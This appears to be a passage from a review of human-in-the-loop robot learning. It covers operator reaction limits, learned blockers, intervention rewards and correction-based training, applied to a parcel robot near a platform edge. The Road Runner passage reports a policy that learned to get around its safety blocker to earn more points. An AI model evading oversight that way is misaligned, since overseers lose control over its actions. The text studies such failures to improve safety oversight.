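If the operator starts to react when the robot is 0.30 m from the edge, the robot goes over before the operator presses the button. To be safe with a 0.30 m buffer, the robot would have to move at 0.22 m/s at most. A good operator anticipates trouble and presses earlier, but will then sometimes stop a robot that would have turned away by itself. A one-second reaction time is not pessimistic for a crowded platform, since the overseer in Saunders and colleagues' experiment needed 0.8 s on average to judge one observation in a simple video game.

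Overriding a robot is also tiring. Kahn and colleagues recorded 1,926 takeovers in six hours, or one every 11 seconds on average. They call constant monitoring tedious and costly, but they did not measure how it affected the operator's reactions.

Operators also disagree about when to intervene. Suppose two operators share the supervision equally, and one stops the parcel robot 1.3 m from the edge while the other waits until 0.5 m. If each intervention subtracts 1 point from the policy's reward, entering the strip between those distances subtracts half a point on average. Whether the robot learns to go there then depends on the reward for the delivery, not on the robot's stopping distance.

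### Four hours of blocking

*Trial without Error* was an early attempt to relieve the operator. A person watched a learning program play three Atari games, slowed down so the person could keep up. If the program was about to take a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the program received a penalty. The person's decisions were used to train a classifier, the *Blocker*, to imitate them. After about four and a half hours the person stopped, and the Blocker took over for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

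| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | none |
| Space Invaders | shooting the player's own barriers | none |
| Road Runner | losing a life on the first level | 1 per 10,000 frames, against 50 without oversight |

In Road Runner, an early Blocker worked until the policy found a corner of the screen where it could lose a life without being stopped and then earn more points by repeating the level. A policy can therefore learn to get around a learned blocker. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20, so a few careless labels can evidently make a blocker much less effective.

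The policy itself did not become fully safe. Even after mastering Pong, it proposed a catastrophic action in about one episode in 80. The attempts stopped only when the researchers froze the policy and made it always choose its most likely action. They attribute these attempts to forgetting, the same problem Lipton and colleagues described. If they had removed the Blocker while training continued, the catastrophes would have returned.

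The researchers also worked out how much labour such oversight takes:

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

Here $C$ is the operator's total time, $t$ is the time per judgement, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N$ is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. In Pong, $0.8 \text{ s} \times 166 \times 120$ comes to about 4.4 hours. Once the policy had mostly learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player can walk off ledges, the estimate is at least a year of watching.

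The parcel robot makes ten decisions a second and can't run in slow motion. If one proposal in 100,000 is dangerous, the operator sees a dangerous proposal every 2.8 hours on average and needs about 333 hours to collect 120 of them. The operator has to react within a second after a typical wait of nearly three hours, and the wait gets longer as the policy improves.

### Each intervention as a negative reward

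*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the operator's interventions as the reward signal. The step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. The operator may also steer for a few steps before handing back control.

The method assumes that people find it easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a crash, a policy that imitates the driver learns to slam on the brakes, while a policy that loses a point for the intervention learns to avoid the situation that led to it. If the operator reacts a second late, the −1 arrives about ten decisions after the parcel robot's actual mistake, but with a discount factor of 0.99, that mistake still loses about 0.9 points.

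With this method, a real robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. It succeeded every time after 20 minutes of training, counting pauses and resets. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success after seven rounds of practice.

How well the policy performs depends heavily on when the person intervenes. In a simulated pen-turning task with a very weak expert, the policy scored 64 when the expert tended to step in at bad actions and 28 when the expert stepped in at random. A tired operator who misses some dangers and reacts to harmless moves would presumably bring the score closer to 28.

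This reward would also give the parcel robot a perfect score for staying parked, unless the operator intervened whenever it made no progress. The robot would then receive the same −1 for stalling beside a kiosk as for nearly hitting a child. Luo and colleagues leave the safety of exploration to future work.

*Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) used human interventions to train a drone to navigate, and reported that it needed substantially less human help afterwards. Kahn and colleagues later trained a network to predict which movements would make the person take over, and the robot chose the movements with the lowest predicted risk. On 2.3 km of new sidewalk, it travelled 87.5 m on average between takeovers, compared with 13.4 m for imitation learning. At the robot's average speed during data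 collection, that is still a takeover about every two minutes, which is far too often for a robot moving next to a drop.

### Corrections as good examples

An operator who steers the robot out of trouble also shows it what to do instead. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, built HIL-SERL to learn from these corrections. It keeps two stores of experience, one that starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations and one for what happens during training. The operator's corrections go into both, while the policy's own steps go only into the second. Each round of training draws equally from the two stores, so training uses the corrections more often than if it sampled all experience uniformly. A classifier that recognises a finished task supplies the reward, which lets the policy improve on the operator.

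Robot arms trained by reinforcement learning with human corrections inserted memory cards, assembled a shelf and fitted a car dashboard. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and a timing belt took six. Each trained policy succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials, while imitation learning averaged 49.7%. With more demonstrations but no corrections, success fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard.

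The share of steps under human control fell to zero during training. On its own, this is weak evidence that the policy can work without human help, because the operators deliberately stepped in less as it improved. The perfect scores also support that conclusion, though 100 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%.

Luo and colleagues relied mainly on a low-level controller, rather than the operator, to make random exploration safe during this training, which left the operator free to help with the task. The parcel robot could divide the work in the same way, with a predictive filter guarding the edge within its 0.30 m buffer and the operator watching for dangers the filter can't recognise.

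During a takeover, HIL-SERL records the operator's action but not the one the policy proposed, a gap shared by any method that records only executed actions. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, store both. Training pushes the value of the operator's action towards +1 and the value of the rejected proposal towards −1. It then spreads these values, which are the only reward, to earlier steps and adds a term that keeps the policy close to the operator's behaviour.

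This experiment is the most relevant to the parcel robot, because one of its two robots was a four-wheeled delivery model that trained around people. It learned to drive along a 2.5 m wide corridor from about seven minutes of supervised driving, spread over less than 15 minutes. The researchers then tested the policy on its own, with 20 trials of each skill.

| Skill | Trained with interventions | Trained by imitation |
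|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 100% | 25% |
| Passing fixed obstacles | 85% | 50% |
| Passing a walking person | 90% | 45% |
| Stopping for a person who appears suddenly | 100% | 60% |

All 20 emergency stops succeeded, which is encouraging, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The robot also failed two of the 20 trials with a walking person, by colliding or getting stuck, so it still needs an override near passengers.

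### Large robot policies

Since 2025, researchers have used operator corrections to train *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) let such a model attempt a task while an operator sometimes corrected it. A second network learned to estimate how close each situation was to success. The model then trained on both good and bad actions, each labelled by whether it had improved that estimate. On some of the hardest tasks, the robot did more than twice as much work per hour and failed roughly half as often. It made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours.

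Several papers from 2026 deal with flawed corrections. *ROVE* (2026) notes that humanoids are so hard to steer remotely that operators' corrections are often hesitant or wrong, and a policy that imitates them can pick up the same faults. Its method therefore learns which parts of the experience are worth following. *BEE* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a person would correct an action and how consistent that correction would be. The policy must stay close to the person only where people agree. Near a platform edge, for example, operators might all brake equally hard but steer in different directions, so the policy would copy the braking and choose its own steering. The method averaged 91.2%, against 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods, and needed the fewest interventions.

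*UniIntervene++* (2026) uses a learned agent to decide when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control, with a human operator as a backstop. This reduces the operator's workload, but, like the Blocker, the agent may miss a danger that the operator would have seen.

### Safety or help with the task?

In most of these robot studies, operators step in to help with the task. In *Q-OIL* (2026), the supervisor takes over when a robot arm is likely to fail, gets stuck or stops making progress. By contrast, the supervisors in *Learning to Navigate Sidewalks in Outdoor Environments* (2021) take over when a walking robot comes too close to people, gets into danger itself, or leaves the sidewalk and does not return.

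A person may override a robot to prevent danger or to help it with the task. The policy can learn which situations to avoid from the safety interventions, and how to finish the task from the help. A policy that has learned only from help with the task may stop needing help and still pass 10 cm from somebody's face, if nobody objected to that during training. Engineers could give the operator separate buttons for danger and lack of progress. Training could then treat use of the danger button as a safety cost with its own limit, and use of the other button as information about the task.

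The measurements follow the same pattern:

| Study | Why the operator stepped in | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | collisions, streets, driveways | metres between takeovers |
| Luo and colleagues (RLIF) | bad actions in peg and cloth tasks | success |
| Luo and colleagues (HIL-SERL) | bad or unrecoverable states, lack of progress | success, speed, interventions |
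| Peng and colleagues | undesirable driving, including near people | success |

*ReF-HIL* (2026), which tests a robot arm on five tasks, also measures success, interventions and efficiency. None of these studies reports how far the robot stayed from people or edges after the operator left.

Peng and colleagues came closest, with a separate test in which robots had to follow a walking person at about 4 m. A trial failed if the robot came within 1 m, fell more than 5 m behind or lost track of the person. When the person stopped suddenly, the delivery robot passed 17 of 20 trials and a four-legged robot passed all 20. The results do not separate the three kinds of failure, so it is unclear how many, if any, of the delivery robot's three failures were approaches within 1 m. A robot that stopped 1.01 m from the person would also pass, just like one that stopped at 3 m, although at 1 m/s it would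 already be inside the parcel robot's 1.09 m buffer. The delivery robot carried a depth camera, so recording its smallest distance to the person in each trial would have taken little extra work.
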